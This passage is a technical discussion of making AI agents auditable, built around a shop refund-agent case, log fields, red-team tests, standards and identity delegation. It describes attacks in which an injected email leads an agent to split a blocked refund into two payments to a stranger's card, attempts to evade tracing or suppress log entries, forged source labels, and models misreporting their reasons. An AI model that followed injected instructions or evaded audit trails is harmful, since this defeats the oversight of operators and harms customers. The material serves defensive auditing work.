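They also have instructions for it in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which has a category of tests for untraceability. Campus Technology's news report on the guide, *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025), describes the category as masking the source of an agent's actions to avoid audit trails. The security firm Snyk describes it as actions that are hidden or untraceable because of insufficient logging. Campus Technology's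 wording suggests an attacker, while Snyk's would also fit a company that records too little, so the category seems to mix the same two problems as T8.

According to an independent summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, testers simulate attempts to evade tracing, identify which downstream tools an action triggered, and verify the chain of accountability. They also run tasks involving personal, payment or health data to check that the logs remain understandable without exposing that data. The summary covers the completeness of the audit trail separately, in a category on authorisation and control.

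The simplest useful test involves no attack. A tester performs known actions and then looks for them in the log. For the shop, this could go as follows, on a copy of the system with dummy cards:

1. The tester has the agent issue an ordinary refund, attempt one over the limit, issue one that a manager has approved, and attempt one while the payment service is offline.
2. The tester keeps a separate list of what happened, when, and on whose instruction.
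3. A colleague who has seen only the log tries to reconstruct that list.
4. The two compare results. For each action, they check whether an entry exists, whether it includes the amount, the card, the order and the result of the rule check, and whether it leads to the right person and agent.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise a tester cannot tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. Once the log has passed a test under normal conditions, testers can check whether the agent can suppress or alter entries when someone is manipulating it. OWASP AI Exchange includes this check in its plan for penetration tests of agents.

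One measure of success in the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* is the number of malicious actions that went undetected during the test. Testers can count these only because they have a separate list of what they did, and an operator has no such list for real attacks.

Testing a log is in some ways easier than testing a model. If every refund goes through the same few lines of logging code, one test of each path through that code reveals far more than one test of how a model responds to an email. But some logging failures are intermittent, such as entries lost when the system is busy, and estimating how often these happen takes many samples, as it does with a model. Even if 1,000 planted actions all appear in the log, up to 0.3% of real ones could still be missing, or about 600 in 200,000.

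A successful test shows that, on the day of the test, the log would have captured the kinds of actions tested, but it doesn't show who wrote a disputed email in March. If the shop passed the test in February and deleted its March log by mistake, it would still be unable to show the customer who wrote the email.

### What inspection before deployment can establish

Nian and colleagues classify methods for making an agent auditable by when they apply. "Detect" methods apply before deployment, "enforce" methods during a run, and "recover" methods afterwards.

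Detecting, in their sense, means examining code, configuration and third-party components without running the agent. Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records and sends emails. An inspection could find that the code does not log the call that sends an email, that the query for customer records has no step where a person could approve it, or that nothing fixes which version of a component the agent uses. Each of these gaps would make it hard to prove that the agent broke a rule, but does not show that it will break one.

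Inspecting a log format can prove that the records will be inadequate. If the shop's format has no field for approvals and no other system records them, an inspector knows before the first refund that auditors will be unable to tell from the records whether anyone approved it. But finding an approval field in the format does not guarantee that the harness will fill it in correctly or that anyone will keep the log.

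To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers used their own inspection tool, Agent Audit, to scan six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings. Agent Audit rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool misuse, meaning a tool accepted input from the model without validating it.

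The researchers acknowledge that these figures count security flaws and do not measure how auditable the projects are. They still consider the two closely connected, arguing that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That seems too strong, because a tool can accept a dangerous argument and log it accurately, and the log would then be good evidence of what went wrong. The choice of projects also limits the conclusions we can draw. Generative Agents simulates the inhabitants of a small town and MLAgentBench is a benchmark, so their developers had little reason to build an audit trail. The researchers did not examine any commercial system.

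The 617 findings therefore suggest that widely used agent code often lacks basic protections and that an operator should not assume good logging comes with it. The researchers list as an open problem whether a tool could predict gaps in auditability directly from code. Inspection results also depend heavily on the rules used. According to the paper, general-purpose scanners detected none of the configuration flaws specific to the Model Context Protocol.

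Enforcement takes place while the agent runs, in a layer such as Aegis that checks each call before it reaches the tool. This is the only point at which a system can both stop an action and create protected evidence of it. Nian and colleagues therefore reject the idea that blocking makes auditing unnecessary, since blocked actions still need to be explained and allowed ones traced. Such a layer is weaker at establishing responsibility, because it can identify which agent made a call more reliably than who gave that agent the task.

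Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test, but the researchers had selected the attacks, so they were not a random sample of what it would face. Even if they had been, by the rule of three, 48 trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of about 6%. Aegis also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 200,000 harmless actions would produce 2,400 false alarms. Aegis writes a signed record of every call that passes through it, including those it wrongly allows. The record remains useful when the block fails, which is a good reason to combine blocking with logging.

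Recovery comes last and can use only what inspection and enforcement have left behind. In the refund case, inspection could have revealed that the log had nowhere to record an approval, enforcement could have recorded the blocked attempt, and an investigator could have connected that attempt to the two payments.

The table below applies the comparison to each STRIDE threat in the shop. The last column shows which of the two methods would be worse for the shop to lose.

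| Threat | What a test can show | What a record can show | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Whether a tester can pass as a customer | Which account or address a request came from, though not who was using it | Test |
| Tampering | Whether a tester can alter a stored refund request | Whether someone altered a particular request, if the record is tamper-evident | Test |
| Repudiation | Whether known actions appear in the log, complete and attributed | What happened in the disputed run, and on whose authority | Record |
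| Information disclosure | Whether the agent will reveal one customer's address to another | Which data went out and to whom, so that the shop can warn the people affected | Test |
| Denial of service | How much traffic stops the agent from answering | When the trouble began and where the traffic came from | Test |
| Elevation of privilege | Whether an account with read-only access can issue a refund | Which account issued a particular refund, and under which permission | Test |

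## What a record of a tool call must contain

The shop can choose its log fields by starting from the questions an auditor will ask about a run: what the agent did, what led up to it, whether the rules allowed it, and who is responsible for it.

### From questions to fields

To reconstruct a tool call, an auditor needs the tool's name and version, the exact arguments and the result. An entry such as "refund tool called" does not show whether the refund went to the customer's own card or a stranger's. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. They call such an action covered but not recoverable. The result should include any reference number the tool returned, such as the payment company's, so that an auditor can match the harness's entry with that company's own log. The version is needed because an update can change what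 the same arguments mean, for example by switching the refund tool's unit from dollars to cents.

A record needs separate fields for time and order because clocks on different machines drift apart. The harness should therefore number the calls in each run as well as timestamp them. Existing logs often lack even the time. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about sequences of actions. The logs never included timestamps and rarely included approvals. The program caught most attack chains, but because the logs lacked this information, it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

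The auditor also needs to know what the agent had read. Ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on. In the refund case, the card number was in the email but not in the customer's file. An auditor can establish this only if the harness recorded which texts were in the model's input when the model made the call. If the number appears only in the email, the agent almost certainly got it there. The harness can store each text once and put its identifier and hash in every entry that depends on it.

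The harness has to label the source of each piece of text itself, because an attacker can write a false label into an email or web page. In the replay study, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

A provider can change a model without changing its general name. OpenTelemetry therefore has one field for the model the harness requested, such as gpt-4, and another for the model that answered, such as gpt-4-0613. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tool descriptions and settings. The record needs only a version number or hash for each of these if the organisation keeps every old version.

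To judge whether a call was allowed, the auditor needs the decision, the reason for it, and the rule applied, including its version. The reason should come from the code that applied the rule. If the organization also keeps the model's explanation, that should go in a separate field, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

The record of an approval should identify the person who gave it, the time, the exact call and what the person saw. It should also count how many times the harness has used the approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found that an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can act several times on one approval. If a manager approves a $480 refund and the harness crashes just after paying it, the restarted run might pay it again.

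A complete record of the first $240 refund could look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run, call and position | Run 7714; call c-04; fourth call in the run |
| Time | Sent at 10:42:07, answered at 10:42:09 |
| Agent and account | Mail agent, under the shared service account |
| Tool and version | Refund tool, version 3.2 |
| Arguments | $240.00; order 20518; card ending 9031 |
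| Result or error | Accepted, with the payment company's reference |
| Inputs the agent had read | Customer's email; order lookup; refusal of call c-03 |
| Model and configuration | Model that answered; versions of the instructions, tool descriptions and settings |
| Policy decision and reason | Allowed; refund limit, version 2; amount not over $300 |
| Human approval | None requested |
| Related attempt | c-03, blocked |

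The approval field contains "none requested" because an empty field could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that someone did and the harness failed to record it.

### Blocked calls, retries and fallbacks

A harness that logs a call only when the tool returns a result has no record of the calls it blocked, such as a $480 refund. It should instead open an entry as soon as the model's reply arrives, before checking the call against the rules, and complete the entry afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the unfinished entry shows that a call was under way.

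Retries need their own entries because either the model or the harness can start one. Suppose the payment company's response to a $240 refund request gets lost, and the harness sends the request again. If the payment company pays both but the harness logs only the final success, the auditor finds two payments and one entry. She cannot tell whether the model asked for two refunds or the vendor's harness sent one request twice, which could matter a lot in a dispute between the shop and the vendor. Each attempt should therefore have an entry that records what started it and, if it is a retry, which attempt it repeats.

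A field that records only success or failure can also mislead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests by Zhu and colleagues in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because the agents trusted the data. A log that recorded only "success" for such a call would hide the cause of any later errors.

A fallback is what a system does when its usual component is unavailable. The harness might switch to a cheaper model, or allow small refunds while the service that checks them is down. An entry that reads "allowed" looks the same whether the rule was checked or skipped, so the record needs a separate field or entry for the fallback. Nian and colleagues consider this one of the most neglected areas of existing tools, whose traces rarely mark retries, fallbacks, approvals or hand-offs as identifiable phases.

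An agent can fail by not making a required tool call. If the shop requires the agent to email a customer after every refund and the agent doesn't, there is no call to record. An auditor can detect the omission only if the record also contains the duties that applied at the time. Such omissions are probably common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of coding agents by Feng and colleagues in which unmet duties outnumbered explicitly forbidden actions.

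### Five dimensions, applied to the refund log

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each covering one part of a complete verdict: the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. They define two metrics for each dimension.

Suppose the shop's harness logs only the calls that it ran. Each entry has the time, tool, arguments, policy decision and result, but there is no field for approvals. The run consisted of five actions:

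1. The agent read the email.
2. It looked up the order, including the card on file.
3. It tried to refund $480, and the harness blocked the call.
4. It refunded $240 to the card in the email.
5. It refunded another $240 to the same card.

Suppose also that the shop has since written two new rules and wants to know whether this run would have complied. The splitting rule forbids the agent from paying any refund on an order once the harness has blocked one on that order in the same run. The card rule requires a person to approve any refund to a card that is not on file.

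| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics | Refund log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions in the record | 0.8 |
| | | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields, for recorded actions | 1.0 |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases in the record | 0.67 |
| | | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases | 1 step |
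| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the run complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can decide | 0.5 |
| | | Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it | Undefined, as no violation appears |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | 0 |
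| | | Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered | Stops at the shared account |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Integrity strength: a four-level scale from no protection to signed entries | Lowest level, if staff can edit the log |
| | | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record | Nothing to check |

The log has entries for four of the five actions, so its coverage is 0.8. Its fidelity is 1 because fidelity measures only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect, and all four entries have them. If the two refund entries each needed five fields and lacked the card number, fidelity would be (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9. A log that recorded only "tool called" for every action would have a coverage of 1 but a fidelity close to 0.

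For the lifecycle metrics, the run has three phases: gathering information, the refused attempt and the payments. The log shows two of them, and the missing phase is one step long. Gap burden is useful for longer runs, where two logs might each cover 90% of the phases while one is missing a single step and the other is missing 1,000.

A run counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on each of seven metrics. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe the quality of an audit or the resources it would need. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds. If the shop required a coverage of 0.8, the refund log would meet that threshold even though its most important entry is missing. For actions that move money, the shop should probably require full coverage, including refused calls.

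Coverage is also hard to measure during an audit. An auditor who has only this log and finds four entries can't tell whether the agent took more than four actions, because, unlike a tester, she has no separate list of actions to compare them with.

The researchers also propose an "Auditability Card", a short disclosure that developers would publish with an agent system. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they acknowledge that the tool does not cover chains of delegation and has no built-in way to recover lost logs.

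### A missing action and a missing field

The shop's log fails on both new rules, but in different ways.

A program checks the splitting rule by looking for a blocked refund followed by a payment on the same order. Every entry has the order number, time and policy decision that the program needs. It finds two payments and no blocked refund, so it reports that the run complied, even though the run broke the rule twice.

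To check the card rule, the program compares the card that received the refund with the card on file. They differ, so it looks for an approval, but the log has no field for one. An approved refund would have produced the same entry as an unapproved one, so the program should report that the record does not show whether the refund was approved.

The card rule falls under the result that Nian and colleagues proved about missing fields. Their proposition, in simplified form:

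- Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs.
- Let S be the set of steps whose entries could supply those fields. For the card rule, S includes the order lookup, the refunds and any approval.
- The record can decide the rule only if every field in F appears in the entry for at least one step in S. Otherwise, the rule is undecidable from that record.

The fields recovered from all the steps in S must together include all of F, which is impossible if any field in F is missing from every entry. Omitting a field therefore affects every rule that needs it.

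The formal version is slightly too strict because it treats a field as necessary whatever the other fields contain, even though a missing field matters only when the verdict depends on it. The shop's $300 rule mentions approval, so on a literal reading, a log that omits approvals can't be used to check that rule either. But two refunds of $240 are under the limit and needed no approval, so the log is enough to check them.

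The proposition does not protect against a missing action. The decidability rate counts the splitting rule as decided even though the verdict is wrong, which is why the log scores 0.5. For an auditor, a missing action is more dangerous than a missing field. She can see that the approval field is missing and that she needs other evidence, but if the $480 attempt is missing, she gets a confident false answer and has no reason to look further.

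The rules also need different fixes. Adding an approval field would settle the card rule for future refunds, but the verdict on the splitting rule would still be false. To fix that, the harness has to record blocked calls. Numbering each call when the model's reply arrives would also help, because a log with calls 1, 2, 4 and 5 has a visible gap. A well-designed checker would then report the splitting rule as undecided until someone accounts for call 3.

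If a log lacks a whole phase, such as approval, numbering cannot show whether the phase never happened or the harness did not record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but regard this as an open problem. Their metrics also cover only structural rules, which a program can check against fields. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" requires judgement about meaning, so no list of fields would let a program decide whether it was followed.

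### What standards and agencies ask for

NIST covers logging in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. Control AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log and explain why those types are adequate for later investigations. AU-3 lists what each record must establish: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. AU-12 requires the system to be able to generate records of the chosen events containing this information.

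An organisation could satisfy all three controls and still have a poor record of an agent's run. AU-3 does not specifically require a call's arguments, the texts that led to it or the model's version. Whether blocked calls appear depends on what the organisation selected under AU-2. An optional enhancement to AU-3 suggests adding details such as the access rules that a system applied and the individual users of a group account, both of which the shop would need.

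The Model Context Protocol specification advises software that calls tools to log their use for audit purposes, but does not define what the log should contain. In the 2025 versions, a tool call has an identifier, a tool name and arguments, and the reply contains a result and can indicate an error. Neither has a standard field for the time, a policy decision or an approval.

OpenTelemetry's format is the most detailed of these for tool calls, and it is changing quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and 1.41 made the tool's name compulsory in the title of a tool-call span. A log that an auditor may read years later should therefore include the version of the format it uses.

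The format leaves out approvals, the tool's version and any policy decision. It describes a tool's execution, and a blocked call is never executed. OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems store sensitive text separately and put references to it in the trace, which would suit an audit trail well. But the documentation still lists a shared way of writing those references as a to-do item.

National cyber agencies have asked for broader logging but have not specified fields. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), recommends comprehensive logging by default, unified logs of all exchanges between agents, and results that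 people can read. It also recommends that operators record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and that they prioritize reviewing cases where a safeguard stopped an action or a person refused it. Such reviews are possible only if the log includes refusals.

| Field | NIST AU-3 | OpenTelemetry | Model Context Protocol message | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
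| Run and call identifiers | Not specified | Yes, where available | Call only | Not specified |
| Tool and version | Source of the event | Tool name only | Tool name only | Tool used |
| Arguments | Not specified | Opt-in | Yes | Not specified |
| Result or error | Outcome | Error type; result is opt-in | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs the agent had read | No | Opt-in | No | Information retrieved |
| Model and configuration | No | Model; instructions are opt-in | No | Not specified |
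| Policy decision and reason | Optional enhancement | No | No | Refusals implied, reasons not specified |
| Human approval | Not specified | No | No | Requires approvals, but does not specify a record of them |

The table compares documents with different purposes, so a gap is not necessarily a defect. A protocol for sending messages, for example, does not need to store approvals. But an operator that adopts all four would still have to design its own fields for policy decisions and approvals, and the two new refund rules depend on those fields.

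The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that long chains of reasoning and a lot of context produce large logs that are often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. They recommend storage-efficient methods that keep critical information, but they do not define what is critical. One way to decide is to list the questions an auditor would ask and record what is needed to answer them.

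### What long runs add

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for hours cannot keep its whole history in context. The harness shortens the conversation, saves notes for later and may hand parts of the job to other agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls these movements of information "state transfers" and argues that each needs a record, as a tool call does. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information in rewriting, or fail to restore an earlier state completely.

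Suppose a shop employee starts the agent with an instruction to send refunds only to cards on file. The conversation later grows too long, so the harness replaces the early messages with a summary that omits the instruction. The agent then refunds a customer to a new card. A log of tool calls would show a payment that broke the instruction, but not that the model no longer had it. In tests by Wang and colleagues that the paper cites, methods for shortening conversations kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

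Each time text is shortened, the harness should record which constraints and identifiers survived and keep a reference to the full text. A program can check whether an order number is still present by matching characters. But checking whether a paraphrase preserves a constraint such as "only to cards on file" takes a second model, which can make mistakes and might be influenced by a hostile email. The paper recommends extracting the user's constraints before the agent reads anything untrusted, and recording the checking model's input and output so an auditor can review them.

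Memory lengthens the delay between cause and effect. The agent might read the fraudulent email and save a note that this customer prefers refunds to the card ending 9031. A week later, a different run retrieves the note and pays. That run's log would show that the agent relied on the shop's own memory, which looks trustworthy. To trace the note back to the email, an auditor needs a record of each memory's source, how far the shop trusts that source, and who or what wrote the note. The shop also has to keep the original conversation for as long as the memory exists, or the auditor won't be able to trace the payment past the note.

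Some systems periodically merge old memories, which can turn "the email asks for refunds to card 9031" into "refunds go to card 9031". Zhan and colleagues call this loss of qualification "authority collapse" and found it in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system they tested. Storing each memory with a label for its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The harness should also record which older memories a new one replaces.

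Trust labels can become too coarse to be useful. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of any text in it, one hostile email causes a whole morning's work to be labelled untrusted. A harness can avoid this by summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or by tracking the source of each claim.

A similar problem arises when one agent passes a task to another. The mail agent might tell a refund agent that the customer has confirmed her new card. The refund agent's log would then contain a clear instruction from the mail agent but no mention of the email. The record of a hand-off should include the task, the sources it was based on, the permissions granted with it and the result returned.

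Undoing a step can also leave intermediate results on the inference server (the computer that runs the model), which often keeps them to avoid processing the same text again. Zhang and Yang, whom the paper also cites, examined 63 cases in which an agent had abandoned a line of work. In 25 of them, results left on the server changed a later decision although the abandoned text was no longer in the request, so even a perfect transcript would not reveal the cause. The paper recommends that the harness record which server session goes with each restored state, or note that the provider does not disclose it. The shop would probably have to settle for the note, because commercial providers often hide this information.

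For an agent that operates a screen, the record should include the original screenshot and what the agent clicked. A harness can usually rerun a command to see its output, but it cannot retrieve an earlier view of a web page that has changed. Archiving screenshots for 1,000 transfers can take hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for text records that only point to stored content.

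### How much the additional records help

The researchers tested their format on 240 simulated runs, comparing it with OpenTelemetry-style traces and with a log that recorded only tool calls. Half the runs were harmless. The other half each contained a deliberate fault, with 20 runs for each of six types: injected instructions with a false source, lost constraints, merged memories with too much authority, reused approvals, incomplete restoration, and violations by a secondary agent.

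| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style trace, which had no lasting record of approvals, flagged 42 harmless runs, many of them because the agent had taken a privileged action that someone had approved. The full format detected 118 of the 120 faults. Simple comparisons found almost all of these, since the checks without a model missed only the ten runs in which a paraphrase had dropped a constraint.

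The researchers then removed groups of fields to see which helped to locate the faulty step. The share of correct identifications fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without the authorisation and server-session fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons before and after rewriting. This supports recording what the agent had read, the field that ordinary tool logs most often omit.

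The gap between the formats is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers chose faults that closely match the fields their format adds. For example, no checker can detect a reused approval from a log that does not count uses, so that fault was bound to go undetected in the older formats. The results show that the new fields work as intended, but not how often such faults occur in real systems. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 120 harmless runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test the format with live models in production.

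Overhead seems a weaker objection. The median time to record a transfer was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight types, and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, shortening a conversation. The average record was 524 bytes. A company with a million runs a day and 1,000 transfers in each would accumulate about half a terabyte daily, not counting the texts the records refer to. These figures exclude the checks that need a model, which take much longer.

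An operator can add these records in stages. The researchers suggest starting with tool calls and approvals, then adding labels for the sources of inputs, then rewrites, and finally the state of the inference server. For the shop, an entry for every attempted refund, with its policy decision and any approval, would already be enough to check both the splitting rule and the card rule.

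## Tracing an action to a person, an agent and a permission

Every entry in the shop's refund log can be traced only to the shared service account. Recording more about each call would not change that, because the harness can only record the identities that the shop's login system gives it. To trace a refund to a person, the shop has to change how its agent logs in.

### Why agents are harder to identify than people

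Most login systems assume that a person signs in and receives a token, a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for passing on such access, lets a traveller, for example, allow an online calendar to read her airline bookings without giving the calendar her password.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents break two of OAuth's assumptions: that a person is present to consent, and that access passes only once, from one program to one service. Operators who use unmodified OAuth for agents therefore end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a fixed key with broad access.

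When an agent reuses a user's token, the log doesn't show that the agent acted. If a clerk at the shop lent the agent her token, the payment company would log the agent's refund as hers. The shop might then blame her for the agent's mistake, or she might blame the agent for a refund she made herself. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from Auth0, a company that sells login systems, calls this an audit gap. The same thing can happen when an agent runs on an employee's computer under her account. NIST warned against running agents this way in August 2026, according to the Japanese trade press (@IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*).

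A shared account hides the person as well, since several programs and employees use it.

The shop might also run 50 copies of its mail agent at once on a busy morning, each for a few minutes. The copies have the same name, model and instructions but have read different emails, so a log entry that identifies only "the mail agent" doesn't show which copy read the hostile one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that separate user accounts distinguish only between different users' AI systems, so they don't solve this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers fine enough to separate otherwise identical copies. The shop also has to keep its list of identifiers long after the copies stop running.

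Finally, the chain can break when agents pass tasks to each other. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log contains B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run, so an auditor with only this log couldn't trace the call back past B.

### The refund as the payment company sees it

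Suppose the shop gives up the shared account. A clerk now logs in to start each morning's run, and every run gets its own identity. The agent makes the same mistake as before and pays $240 to the card in the email. The payment company's entry could change as follows, again with invented details:

| | Shared account | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The shop's merchant account | The shop's merchant account |
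| Person whose authority the agent used | Not recorded | staff-12 |
| Acting party | Shared service account | Mail agent, run 7714 |
| Customer | Not recorded | Customer 3382, identified only by an email |
| Permission | Any refund | Refunds, until 10:43:07 |
| Payment | $240 to card ending 9031 | $240 to card ending 9031 |
| Link to the shop's log | None | Run 7714, call c-04 |

With separate identities, the payment company can ask the shop about one run and one clerk.

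The customer never logged in. If the shop identified her in her row only as "customer 3382", a later reader might assume she had proved who she was, and the entry would become false evidence against her. The record should therefore include how the shop identified each party.

### From login to payment

The shop first needs a way to issue an identity to each run. SPIFFE is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and its companion software, SPIRE, can check which program is asking for one. SPIFFE is one possible way to identify agents, according to a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper also suggests SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across several systems.

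Next, the harness needs a token that identifies both the clerk and the run. The standard for this is RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The harness sends two tokens to the shop's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The "subject token" represents the clerk and the "actor token" represents the run. The server checks both and issues a new token for use at the payment company. Its contents could look like this:

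```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.payments.example",
  "sub": "staff-12",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-agent/run-7714" },
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "exp": 1789987387
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The outer "sub" is the person represented, and "act" is the party acting for her. The "scope" field is the permission, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here one minute after the first $240 refund. The server would normally sign the whole token so that the payment company can detect changes.

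Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting for someone else. The alternative is impersonation, in which the service receiving the token cannot tell the agent from the clerk. The standard allows both. The actor token is optional, and if a developer leaves it out, the server can issue only an impersonation token. That token would work just as well for making payments, so the shop might not notice the omission until someone disputed a payment.

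A signature also proves only that someone used the server's key. NIST's guidance on protecting tokens cites an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The attackers stole more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Someone with the shop's key could forge a token containing any clerk and any run.

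### Hand-offs and narrower permissions

If the mail agent passes the refund to a separate refund agent, the server can nest one "act" field inside another. The outer field identifies the refund agent, and the inner field identifies the mail agent that acted before it. The payment company can trace the refund back through the chain to the clerk.

Under the standard, though, earlier actors are listed for information only. The payment company may base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, but not on the nested history. If an agent it distrusts had handled a refund request two steps earlier, the company could not refuse the refund for that reason.

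The history is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to a mailing list, points out that the nested entries have no protection of their own, so a chain may describe a sequence of hand-offs that never took place. The reader has to trust the server that assembled it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six common formats for preserving and checking such chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to indicate what type of party an actor is. Both of these 2026 documents are drafts and may still change.

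Each hand-off is also a chance to reduce what the next agent can do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would prohibit agents from passing on more permission than they have. It also recommends time limits and suggests that operators may cap the length of a chain.

How much this helps depends on how precise the permissions are. The sample token's "refund.create" would allow both $240 payments. A permission for "refunds on order 20518, up to $300 in total, to the card on file" would have blocked both, because neither went to that card. Without the card condition, the $300 limit would still have blocked the second payment, provided the payment company kept a running total. But OAuth leaves the meaning of each permission to the service that receives it, so the shop can impose such limits only if the payment company has built support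 for them.

Short expiry times matter because cancelling one token does not automatically cancel others derived from it. If the shop withdrew the clerk's access at 10:41, the agent's token could still work until it expired at 10:43:07, unless the shop had built a way to pass the cancellation on.

### Linking the logs

Even with good tokens, the evidence is spread across several systems. The login system records the clerk's sign-in, the harness records the blocked $480 attempt, and the payment company records the two refunds. Auth0 recommends attaching one stable identifier, such as a run number, to the approval request, the agent's work and every call to an outside service.

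In the refund case, an investigator could start with either payment, find "run 7714" in the payment company's entry, and look up that run in the harness's log, where she would find the blocked call. Without the shared identifier, she would have to match entries by time and amount, which is unreliable when two refunds of $240 go to the same card within seconds.

A faulty harness could attach the wrong run number, so the number is worth checking against something the harness did not choose, such as the payment company's own reference number. The payment company also has to agree to store the run number. If it discards the number, its record of the money leaving the shop can't be matched to the run that way.

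### From proposals to products

Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before working out how to connect them to ordinary logins. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three design choices: which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The paper also proposes an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the specific copy, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who received reports of a financial scam could match the identifier in a transaction to a card and ask the operator to investigate. The paper presents this as an option to study and does not call for immediate adoption.

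South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, combined the idea with existing login standards. In their design, one token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can include limits, an expiry time and an address for audit records.

This differs from RFC 8693 in where the evidence against repudiation comes from. In the sample token above, it comes from the shop's server, which records that the clerk was involved. In the design by South and colleagues, the delegation is signed with the clerk's own key, so the shop cannot forge one without that key. The signature still shows only that the key was used, but the evidence no longer depends entirely on the shop.

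The researchers also consider agents that hand off tasks in ordinary language. The receiving agent translates its instructions into precise permissions, such as read-only access to certain columns of a table, and asks the user or the first agent to approve them. The system logs both the translation and the approval, which would give an auditor a specific record to compare with later actions. But the translation can be wrong, and the researchers leave testing its reliability to future work.

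In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked for comments on how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and connect those actions to a human authorisation. Their initial project covered agents inside organisations but excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not have covered a customer's own agent writing to a shop for a refund.

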